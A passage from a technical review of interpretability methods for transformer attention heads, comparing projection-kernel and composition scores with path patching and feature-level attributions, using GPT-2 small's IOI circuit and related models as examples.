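The lower limit on PK follows from the subspaces' orthogonal complements. Yamagiwa and colleagues show that for two subspaces of dimension m, the PK between their complements is d − 2m + PK. For subspaces of unequal dimensions m and n, this becomes d − m − n + PK. This value can't be negative, so PK is at least m + n − d.

Unrelated subspaces have an average PK of mn/d, so raw values for units of different sizes aren't comparable. For k heads of one layer taken together, the average with an unrelated target head is about 5.3k, and the maximum is 64. PK can therefore exceed the average by at most about 59 when k is 1, 32 when k is 6, 5 when k is 11, and 0 when k is 12.

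Dividing PK by m or by n gives two different shares. PK/m is still the average share of the source's output that the target can read, while PK/n is the share of the target's read subspace that the source covers. For a whole layer and one later head, PK/n is 1 and PK/m is 64/768, or about 0.08. Both values are the same for every such pair, so neither division makes the layer-level score informative.

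### Averages, maxima and cutoffs

Averaging PK over pairs of heads only partly avoids the full-span problem. For one target, the sum over a layer's heads is $\operatorname{tr}\bigl((\sum_h P_h)P'\bigr)$. If the 12 write subspaces were mutually orthogonal, the projections would sum to the identity matrix and the average would be 64/12, or 5.3, for every target. The average can vary only because the layer's write subspaces cover some directions more than others.

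Heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small share directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues averaged PK over the 66 pairs of heads in each layer, comparing weights of the same type. Most of these averages exceeded 7.65, the mean over all pairs in the model, whereas orthogonal subspaces would have a PK of 0. The averages rose with depth for query and key weights and fell for value and output weights. For the composition score and Simple-CS, the averages stayed near the overall mean of 0.05, varying slightly in the early layers and the last one. These averages measure how similar the heads in a layer are, not communication between layers, since heads in the same layer can't read one another's output.

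An average can also hide a strong link. Two layers have 144 pairs of heads between them, and if one pair has a PK of 16 while the rest average 5.3, the mean rises by only 0.07. The maximum would show that pair's score but not how the other 143 are distributed below it. A layer-level summary is therefore more useful if it includes the mean, the maximum and which pair has the maximum.

Another option is to keep only the layer's strongest directions, so that the directions kept no longer span the whole residual stream. Suppose a layer writes along $e_1$ to $e_4$ with strengths 10, 9, 8 and 1. Target A reads $e_1$ and $e_4$, and target B reads $e_2$ and $e_3$.

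| Directions kept | Share of squared strength | PK with A | PK with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 74% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 100% | 2 | 2 |

The cutoff determines which target ranks higher. The effective rank, which Yamagiwa and colleagues computed for single heads, is one way to choose it without a threshold. It divides each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_i$ and takes $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, which is 64 for a head with 64 equal singular values and close to 1 when one dominates. In GPT-2 small the average was fairly close to 64, but some heads were noticeably lower, especially in their output weights. The layer in the table has an effective rank of about 3.4, or 3.0 if the shares come from squared singular values, so this method also depends on a convention. Any cutoff should also use the OV matrices, because the singular values of $W_O$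 alone are partly arbitrary.

### Feed-forward blocks

*Emergent Specialization* (2025) writes a feed-forward block as $W_{out}\,\phi(W_{in}x+b_{in})+b_{out}$, where x is the normalized stream vector and φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. In GPT-2 small, $W_{in}$ is 3,072 × 768 and $W_{out}$ is 768 × 3,072. If both have full rank, the block reads from and writes to all 768 dimensions, so its PK is 64 with any head and 768 with any other block.

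Single neurons are small enough to compare with heads. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) follows earlier work by Geva and colleagues in expressing the block's output, without biases, as a sum over neurons. Each neuron reads with one vector and writes another, $w_i$, scaled by its activation. Its PK with a later head is therefore the share of $w_i$'s squared length that lies in the head's read subspace. The average for unrelated directions is 64/768, or about 0.08. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so this method gives many scores for each block instead of one.

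Applied to $W_{out}$, the composition score is again a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{CS}(T,W_{out})^2=\sum_i\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert^2}\;\mathrm{CS}(T,w_i)^2 .$$

The weights in this average depend on the lengths of the write vectors but not on how active the neurons are, so a neuron with a long write vector counts heavily even if it almost never activates. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, even the lengths are partly arbitrary. Its feed-forward blocks use SwiGLU, which passes one reading of the stream through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second reading. Doubling the second reading and halving the neuron's write vector leaves the output and the neuron's PK unchanged but alters the neuron's weight in the average.

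Scoring a route from an earlier head to a later one through a feed-forward block is harder. The product $W_{out}W_{in}$ has the right shape, but it describes a block without the nonlinear function, in which every neuron responds in proportion to its input. A real neuron's response to the earlier head's output also depends on everything else in the residual stream at that position.

Yamagiwa and colleagues, like Elhage and colleagues, leave feed-forward blocks out of their method. Some recent work they cite does use feed-forward weights but divides the model into smaller parts. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposes these weights, along with the QK and OV matrices, into singular directions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the weights of a replacement model, a more interpretable stand-in for the original, and corrects them for interference.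 *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes Q-, K- and V-composition as links from one whole layer to the next. It identifies the links its two-layer model needs by ablation, disabling them and measuring the effect.

### Inlet and outlet scores

PK between single heads can also show which heads are strongly linked to many others. Yamagiwa and colleagues define two scores for this and compute each separately for OQ, OK and OV.

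- **Inlet score:** each source head picks the later head with which it has the highest PK. A target head's inlet score is the sum of its PK values with the sources that picked it.
- **Outlet score:** each target head picks the earlier head with which it has the highest PK. A source head's outlet score is the sum of its PK values with the targets that picked it.

| Pairing | Highest inlet score | Highest outlet score |
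|---|---|---|
| OQ | L10H7 (161) | L7H6 (243) |
| OK | L5H1 (141) | L4H7 (264) |
| OV | L4H7 (228) | L0H1 (202) |

Each source counts only toward its best-matching target, so small differences in PK can have large effects. If ten sources each have a PK of 12.0 with one target and 11.9 with another, the first target gains 120 and the second gains nothing.

A head's layer also affects its scores. A head in layer 1 can be the target of only the 12 heads in layer 0, while a head in layer 11 can be the target of 132. Inlet scores favor late heads further because the 12 heads in layer 10 can only have targets in layer 11. Outlet scores favor early heads in the same way. Yamagiwa and colleagues found high inlet scores mainly in middle and late layers and high outlet scores in early to middle ones, which is roughly what this bias alone would produce. They considered dividing by the number of candidate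 heads but decided not to because doing so inflated the inlet scores of early heads.

The bias can't explain L4H7's inlet score for OV. L4H7 has only 48 heads before it, yet it scores higher than L11H3, which has 132 heads before it and the second-highest score, 181.

### Head L4H7

L4H7, which was not in the IOI circuit, stood out in the PK diagram of GPT-2 small because many earlier heads had high OV scores with it, and it had high OK scores with many later heads. It also ranked third in outlet score for both OQ and OV. Yamagiwa and colleagues reasoned that a head with these connections might collect what earlier heads have written at a position and pass it on at the same position. It would then be an identity head, meaning one that attends mainly to its own position.

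To test this, they ran the model on 128 sequences, each made of 100 random tokens repeated once, and measured each head's average attention from a position to itself. L4H7 scored 0.358, the sixth highest of the 144 heads and well above the roughly 0.03 expected from a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions. But nearly two thirds of its attention still goes to other positions, and the five higher scores, all from heads in layers 0 and 1, ranged from 0.639 to 0.966.

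Attending to its own position isn't enough to make a head a hub. L0H3 has the highest identity score but isn't among the top ten outlet heads for any pairing. Hubs also don't have to be identity heads, since L7H6 has the highest outlet score for OQ but isn't among the top ten identity heads. Results from BLOOM-560M partly support a connection between identity heads and hubs. Its identity head L6H3 has by far the highest outlet score for OK, at 627, and the sixth-highest inlet score for OV. Another identity head, L5H2, has the third-highest inlet score for OV, but the two heads above it are not among the model's top identity heads.

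Yamagiwa and colleagues caution that the residual stream already carries information from layer to layer without any head's help. When L4H7 attends to its own position, it adds a transformed copy of information that later heads can also read directly from the stream. The copy might be redundant, or it might matter if L4H7 moves information from directions that later heads barely read into directions they read strongly. PK can't distinguish these cases, but disabling L4H7 and measuring the effect on later heads could.

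### Heads that share keys and values

Both scores are defined for heads that each have their own query, key, value and output weights. But many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights so that the model runs faster. For example, each layer of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has 14 query heads and two sets of key and value weights, so seven heads share each set.

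Yamagiwa and colleagues handled this by repeating the shared weights for every head in a group. All seven heads then have the same PK with any given source for OK and OV. If one of them is a source's best match, all seven tie, and the match counts in full towards each head's inlet score. Because of these ties, the paper leaves Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct out of its analysis of hubs. Repetition also distorts outlet scores, since the seven identical targets have the same best-matching source, which is counted seven times. It would also make within-layer averages meaningless for key and value weights, because 42 of the 91 pairs of heads in a layer share a set of weights and have a PK of 64, so the average is at least 29.5 even if the other pairs have a PK of 0.

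A simple remedy is to treat each shared key or value matrix as one target, which leaves 48 of each in the model's 24 layers. OQ scores need no change, because each head has its own query weights. Composition scores still differ between heads that share a matrix, because the OK score includes each head's own query weights and the OV score includes its own output weights. But those weights don't read the source's output in these pairings, so these differences don't show that one head has better access to the source than another.

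Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no single stored matrix that plays the role of $W_K$, so one must first choose which matrix to score. A shared matrix $D$ compresses the stream vector into a shorter latent vector. Each head $h$ then computes its keys from the latent vector with its own matrix $U_h$, and its values with another. Using $D$ alone would give every head in the layer the same score, and that score would be the same for keys and values. $U_h$ alone acts on the latent vector, so one can't compare it with directions in the stream. The product $U_hD$ is the natural substitute for $W_K$ because it maps the stream vector to the head's key.

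This product leaves out part of the key, because DeepSeek's design adds a small extra key for rotary position encoding. All heads share this extra key, which is computed directly from the residual stream. One can score it separately or include its directions in each head's key subspace. Including them makes the key subspace larger than the value subspace, which raises the average PK between unrelated heads for OK but not for OV.

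## What a score does and does not show about composition

Two heads compose when the earlier head's output changes what the later head does as the model runs. The composition score and the projection kernel (PK) describe only the weights, so a high score does not establish composition by itself. In a figure caption, Yamagiwa and colleagues take a larger PK to mean that the target head's query incorporates more of the source head's output. Inferring this from the weights requires three premises.

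1. The target head can read what the source head writes.
2. The source head writes it on real inputs, at positions where the target head uses it.
3. The target head's behavior depends on it.

The weights are evidence only about whether the target head can read the output. The other two premises can be false even when the score is at its maximum.

### High scores without composition

Suppose a source head reads the direction $e_3$ and writes $e_1$, and a target head's key reads $e_1$. Each head has one channel, so the OK composition score and PK both equal 1, their maximum.

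The source head may never attend to the relevant position. Suppose only names have a component along $e_3$, and the source head puts 99 percent of its attention on the first token of the text, which isn't a name. Its output along $e_1$ is then at most 1 percent of what it would be if it attended fully to a name. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite several reports of real heads attending excessively to the first token. The target head's attention matters too. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate token heads leave their signal at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads pick it up because they attend from the last token to that position, with an average weight of 0.51, according to Wang and colleagues. If they attended elsewhere, the signal would not reach them, but the OV scores between the same matrices would not change.

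The content may also never occur. If no text produces a component along $e_3$ in the source head's layer, the head writes nothing along $e_1$, wherever it attends. Whether two heads compose therefore depends on the text. A pair that handles indentation in code might compose in a Python file but not in a novel.

Even if the source head writes along $e_1$, a third component may cancel the output before the target head reads it. Suppose a head in a layer between them attends to its own position, reads $e_1$ and writes $-e_1$. The two contributions then sum to zero. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that real models delete information in this way. Some feed-forward neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and some heads that attend mainly to the current token have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues. In the example, the source and the deleting head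 have an OV score of 1, and the deleting head and the target have an OK score of 1. Because the scores ignore signs, a diagram of high scores would look the same if the middle head amplified the signal instead of deleting it.

A signal can also reach the target head without changing its attention. In Q-composition, the source head's output adds $o_i^\top W'_{QK}x_j$ to the attention logit for each position j. If this term is 5 at every position, the attention pattern stays the same, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. This happens when the source's output matches something that all the keys share.

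Yamagiwa and colleagues examined the attention patterns of the hub L4H7, which show some of what a composition score doesn't. But these patterns don't show that any later head depends on L4H7's output.

### Low scores with composition

Only a score of exactly zero rules out a direct linear route between two heads, and pairs of trained heads almost never score exactly zero. A low-scoring pair can still compose if the source head's output is large enough to make up for a small overlap, if a feed-forward block turns that output into something the target head reads well, or if the heads interact through very few of their 64 directions.

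Yamagiwa and colleagues report a possible case of interacting heads with a low score in the IOI circuit. Duplicate token heads and induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads, but the PK between their output weights and an S-inhibition head's key weights is small. These links are missing even from a diagram of the 30 highest-scoring head pairs for each pairing of weights.

This is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads receive the signal mainly through their values, so a low OK score doesn't miss the main route. Some heads do have a significant effect through the keys, but for the duplicate token heads L3H0 and L0H1 this effect is the opposite of their effect through the values.

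The OV scores are a better test, but PK misses the main route there too. Among its 20 highest OV pairs, only one connects two heads with known roles, L10H0 and L11H3, and both are in later layers than the S-inhibition heads. Yet the causal link is strong. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the drop in the model's preference for the right name was at least 88 percent as large as when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' own outputs.

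A short calculation shows how PK could miss such a link. Suppose two heads share one direction perfectly and are otherwise unrelated. Setting the shared direction aside leaves a 63-dimensional subspace for each head, in a space of 767 dimensions. The expected PK is therefore

$$1+\frac{63^2}{767}\approx 6.17,\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{64^2}{768}\approx 5.33$$

for heads that are entirely unrelated. A perfect channel between the heads adds only 0.84 to a score that can reach 64.

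A difference of 0.84 would stand out clearly among random subspaces, where PK has a standard deviation of about 0.11 by Yamagiwa and colleagues' approximation. A value of 6.17 is nearly eight standard deviations above the random average. But trained heads overlap much more than random subspaces do. In GPT-2 small, the average PK between two heads' weights of the same type is 7.65. An otherwise unrelated pair would need about three perfectly shared directions to reach that average, so a pair with only one would not appear in a list of the top 20 or 30 pairs.

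The individual principal angles can show a shared direction that is hidden in their sum. The smallest angle between unrelated 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space is typically about 56 degrees, but it is zero for heads that share a direction exactly. It is therefore worth checking alongside PK when a narrow channel is suspected. The calculation doesn't prove that narrow channels are why the IOI pairs score low, since heads can pass a signal without sharing a direction exactly, and feed-forward blocks may carry some of it.

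### Scores for single directions

Merullo and colleagues found that the ordinary composition score didn't reliably separate heads known to interact from random ones. They then looked for narrow channels by splitting the source head's matrix into what they call components, one for each of its 64 singular directions, and scoring each component against the target head's full matrix.

For a channel that writes along $u_j$ with strength $\sigma_j$, the score simplifies to

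$$\mathrm{CS}(T,S_j)=\frac{\lVert T\,\sigma_j u_j v_j^\top\rVert_F}{\lVert T\rVert_F\,\sigma_j}=\frac{\lVert Tu_j\rVert}{\lVert T\rVert_F}.$$

The channel's strength cancels, so a weak channel can score as high as a strong one. The target's strengths still count. The ordinary score is related to these 64 scores by

$$\mathrm{CS}(T,S)^2=\sum_j b_j\,\mathrm{CS}(T,S_j)^2,$$

where $b_j$ is again channel j's share of the source head's squared strength. One high value can disappear in this average, especially if the channel is weak.

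The two heads that share one direction show how much splitting can help. If both heads spread their strength evenly and the shared direction is one of the source's singular directions, the ordinary score rises only from about 0.036 to 0.039, while the score for the shared channel rises from the same starting value to 0.125.

In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found that one component of each S-inhibition head had a composition score with the name mover head L9H9 that stood out from the rest. For L8H6, this was component 2, the third strongest because they number components from zero. It scored five standard deviations above the head's average. If the head's 64 component scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would typically be only about 2.3 standard deviations above average. For V-composition, two components of the duplicate token head L3H0 had scores with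 the S-inhibition heads that stood out.

They then tested whether the model uses these directions. For a set of IOI sentences, they measured L9H9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the wrong one. This inhibition score is 1 if all the attention goes to the right name.

- **Removing one component:** They set one singular value of an S-inhibition head's OV matrix to zero and ran the model. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 percent. L7H3 was an exception, with little effect on its own.
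- **Keeping one component per head:** With only the top-scoring components left in the S-inhibition heads, the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. With only each head's strongest component left, it fell to 0.04.
- **Replacing a head's output:** They replaced the output of L8H10 with multiples of the direction that its component 1 writes. Depending on the multiple, L9H9 avoided either the first or the second name, regardless of which was right. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

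The comparison between the top-scoring and the strongest components is the most useful for judging the composition score. The ordinary score gives the most weight to the source's strongest directions, but the S-inhibition heads send little of this signal through them. This supports Yamagiwa and colleagues' objection to weighting by strength, at least for this circuit. It doesn't show that PK is the right remedy, because PK counts all 64 directions equally, which also dilutes a channel that uses only one direction.

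Replacing a component's output shows more than removing the component, because it identifies the message the output carries. The direction encodes the position in the sentence of the name to avoid. Wang and colleagues had already separated this position signal from a token signal, which carries the name itself. In a simple formula that fits their experiments, the position signal raises or lowers the model's preference for the right name by 2.31, and the token signal does so by 0.99. No score based on norms could have shown this, because the weights' overlap is the same whatever the message means.

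Merullo and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues that intervening on a subspace can change behavior for reasons other than the apparent one. To check for this, they swapped the signal in the inhibition channel between pairs of nearly identical IOI sentences. The swap removed 97.5 percent of the model's average preference for the right name and changed the answer to match the other sentence in 35 percent of cases. On these two measures, Makelov and colleagues had obtained 111.5 percent and 45.1 percent with a direction optimized for the task, and −8 percent and 0 percent with a baseline. The channel found from the weights came fairly close to the optimized direction, which is good evidence that the channel carries much of the signal.

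The same channel matters beyond the IOI task. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects followed by the same list with one missing, and asked for the missing object. When they set three inhibition components to values chosen for the position of the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64 to 86 percent. Choosing these values requires knowing where the right answer is, so the experiment tests the mechanism but isn't a practical way to improve the model.

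The exact route of the effect is somewhat uncertain in these experiments, because removing a component from an S-inhibition head removes it for every later head, not just L9H9. Some of the effect could therefore pass through other heads.

Single-direction scores can also miss a known interaction, or be high for a component that has little effect on the task being studied. Merullo and colleagues found no component that stood out between the previous token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5, the standard example of K-composition. Component 0 of L8H3 has a high score with L9H9, but removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. L8H3 seems to do something else. On web text, it often attends to words that would be plausible continuations, and in a test with verb-noun pairs it attended from "eating" to "pork" more than from "drinking" to "pork". Steering L9H9 with this component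 gave inconsistent results. The high score may therefore reflect a real connection that the IOI task doesn't use, or one that matters little.

A search over single directions is also more likely to turn up high scores by chance, because each pairing has 608,256 single-direction scores, compared with 9,504 ordinary ones. Merullo and colleagues recovered much of the IOI circuit from single-direction scores, but they started from a component of L7H9 that they already knew was important. Someone searching without that knowledge would have to rule out many more candidates.

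### Singular directions and features

A single-direction score is most useful when the direction stands for what interpretability researchers call a feature, a property the model represents, such as "this name is the second in the sentence". The singular value decomposition finds directions by their strength and requires them to be at right angles. Neither condition depends on what the directions represent, and a head may handle more than 64 features.

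If a source head writes along $e_1$ and $e_2$ with the same strength, any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally valid singular directions. Suppose the target reads only $e_1$. The two components score 1 and 0 if the singular directions are $e_1$ and $e_2$, but both score 0.71 if the directions are at 45 degrees to them. A tiny change in the weights can switch the scores from one pair to the other. This matters in GPT-2 small because many heads have fairly even singular values.

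A signal can also be spread over many components. If the shared direction in the earlier example lies equally in 16 of the source's singular directions, each of those components scores only about 30 percent above chance. Induction may spread its signal this way, because a previous token head has to pass on which of some 50,000 tokens it saw. That would be hard to do with one direction, whereas one direction is enough to mark a name as first or second.

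*Beyond Components*, by Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, uses singular directions to analyze several functions within the same head. If a head has several functions, a single score for the whole head mixes them together. Work published in 2026 by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, as described by Yamagiwa and colleagues, studies in theory and in experiments how the singular vectors of QK matrices correspond to feature directions in the model's activations, the vectors it computes on actual text. The evidence from Merullo and colleagues is mixed. They found one component per head for inhibition, two for duplicate tokens, and no clear component for induction. Whether singular directions match features therefore has to be tested for each pair of heads.

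### Path patching

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to map the IOI circuit, takes four steps.

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and store every head's output for both.
2. Run the IOI sentence again. Replace the source head's output with its output from the other sentence, and hold every other head's output at its original value.
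3. Record the query, key or value that the target head would now compute.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more with only that query, key or value replaced, and let all later components respond. Measure how much the preference for the right name changes.

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, which rules out routes through them, but the feed-forward blocks can still change. A large effect therefore doesn't confirm that the product of the two heads' weights is responsible. Testing that product more directly would require holding the feed-forward blocks fixed too.

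Testing every route with this method takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 28,512 routes from one head to a later head's queries, keys or values, and each needs its own final run. With 200 pairs of sentences, a single task would require about 5.7 million runs. Wang and colleagues avoided this by starting at the output and tracing back only from heads they had already found to matter. Researchers could also narrow the search by first patching the routes with high scores.

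A small patching effect also doesn't prove that a route is unused, because other heads can compensate, as the backup name movers do. If two source heads send the same signal, patching one may change little because the other still sends it.

### Virtual weights between features

Elhage and colleagues use the term virtual weights for the product of one component's output weights and a later component's input weights. The matrix products behind both scores are virtual weights between heads. Researchers can also compute them between features, which gives each end of the connection a meaning.

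Interference makes composition scores hard to interpret. A model can represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, but then their directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose one feature marks French text and another is read by a component that handles Python code. If their directions have a dot product of 0.1, there is a virtual weight between them, but it hardly ever has an effect because the two features rarely occur together.

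Ameisen and colleagues correct for this interference in the replacement model of *Circuit Tracing*. A simple correction of this type would multiply each weight by the source feature's average activation when the target feature is active. The value for the French and Python features would then be near zero. This would help with the premise that the source writes its content on real inputs. However, the result would depend on the texts used for the average, and a high average wouldn't prove that the target depends on the source in any particular text.

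The replacement model also requires training, and its features may not match those the original model uses. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which express the blocks' computation in sparsely active features. Each transcoder reads and writes at the same position, so only attention heads can carry influence between positions. Ameisen and colleagues treated the attention patterns as fixed when they graphed how features influence one another, and did not explain those patterns.

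### QK attributions

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address that gap with a method called QK attribution. They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few features. If the stream vector at the query position is approximately $\sum_m a_m f_m$ and the one at the key position is $\sum_n c_n g_n$, the attention logit becomes

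$$\sum_{m,n} a_m c_n\; f_m^\top W_{QK}\, g_n ,$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders fail to capture. (The formula leaves out the division by the square root of the head dimension.) Each term combines a virtual weight with the two features' activity on this text, and unlike a composition score it keeps its sign.

The method also measures how much each head contributes to a connection between two features in adjacent layers. This amount, the head loading, is the product of the two features' activations, their overlap through the head's OV matrix, and the head's attention between the two positions. It therefore includes the activations and attention for a given text, which the composition score leaves out.

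Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carry the name forward attend to "Sally" partly because of features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of selected heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". This intervention provides causal evidence of what those heads respond to, which attribution alone doesn't provide.

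The sign also matters in another example, where the model is asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend when the color and the object match, and others attend when they don't. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention logit in the first group and lowers it in the second. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". Two heads from different groups would still get the same composition score if their QK matrices differed only in sign.

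The method needs trained autoencoders for every layer, and errors in their reconstructions can hide the part of a mechanism that matters. In a multiple-choice example, such errors prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model had identified the correct answer. The method explains the logit at each position but does not directly explain how the positions compete in the softmax function, so researchers still have to look for inhibitory effects by hand. Compensation by other heads is also a problem for this method. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads.

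For a question about two particular heads, a simpler attribution that needs no autoencoders may be enough. The term $o_i^\top W'_{QK}x_j$ gives the source head's direct contribution to the target head's logit at each position in a given text, apart from the scaling by layer normalization. Comparing the term across positions shows whether it can change the attention pattern or only shifts every logit by the same amount.

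### What an interpreter can claim

Evidence from both weights and interventions supports a link from the S-inhibition head L8H10 to the name mover L9H6. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a high PK for the OQ pairing of these heads, and Wang and colleagues found that L8H10 affects the queries of the name movers, which include L9H6. The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence would justify for this pair.

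| Evidence | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| High PK alone | The directions L8H10 can write overlap more with those L9H6's query can read than is usual for pairs in this model. |
| High composition score alone | L9H6's QK matrix would respond unusually strongly to L8H10's output if inputs were equally large in every direction. |
| PK well above a random baseline | The overlap is larger than one would expect between unrelated subspaces of the same size. |
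| Attribution on a set of texts | On these texts, L8H10's output contributes a measured amount to L9H6's attention logits. |
| Path patching to the name movers' queries | On IOI sentences, L8H10 affects the model's choice of name through the queries of the name movers. |
| Path patching to L9H6's query alone | On IOI sentences, L8H10 affects the model's choice of name through L9H6's query. |
| Path patching of one direction to that query | On IOI sentences, part of this effect passes through that direction. |

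A score, with or without a baseline, supports only the claim that the heads "could compose". Saying that they "compose" requires an intervention, along with the task or texts on which it worked. A baseline can rule out chance overlap between random subspaces, but not overlap between trained heads for other reasons, such as reading the same common directions.

Negative claims need similar care. A low score shows only that the two subspaces overlap little overall, or that their strongest directions don't align. If path patching has no measurable effect, the route made no measurable difference on that task while the rest of the model was intact. Showing that the heads don't compose at all would require testing other texts and ruling out compensation by other heads.
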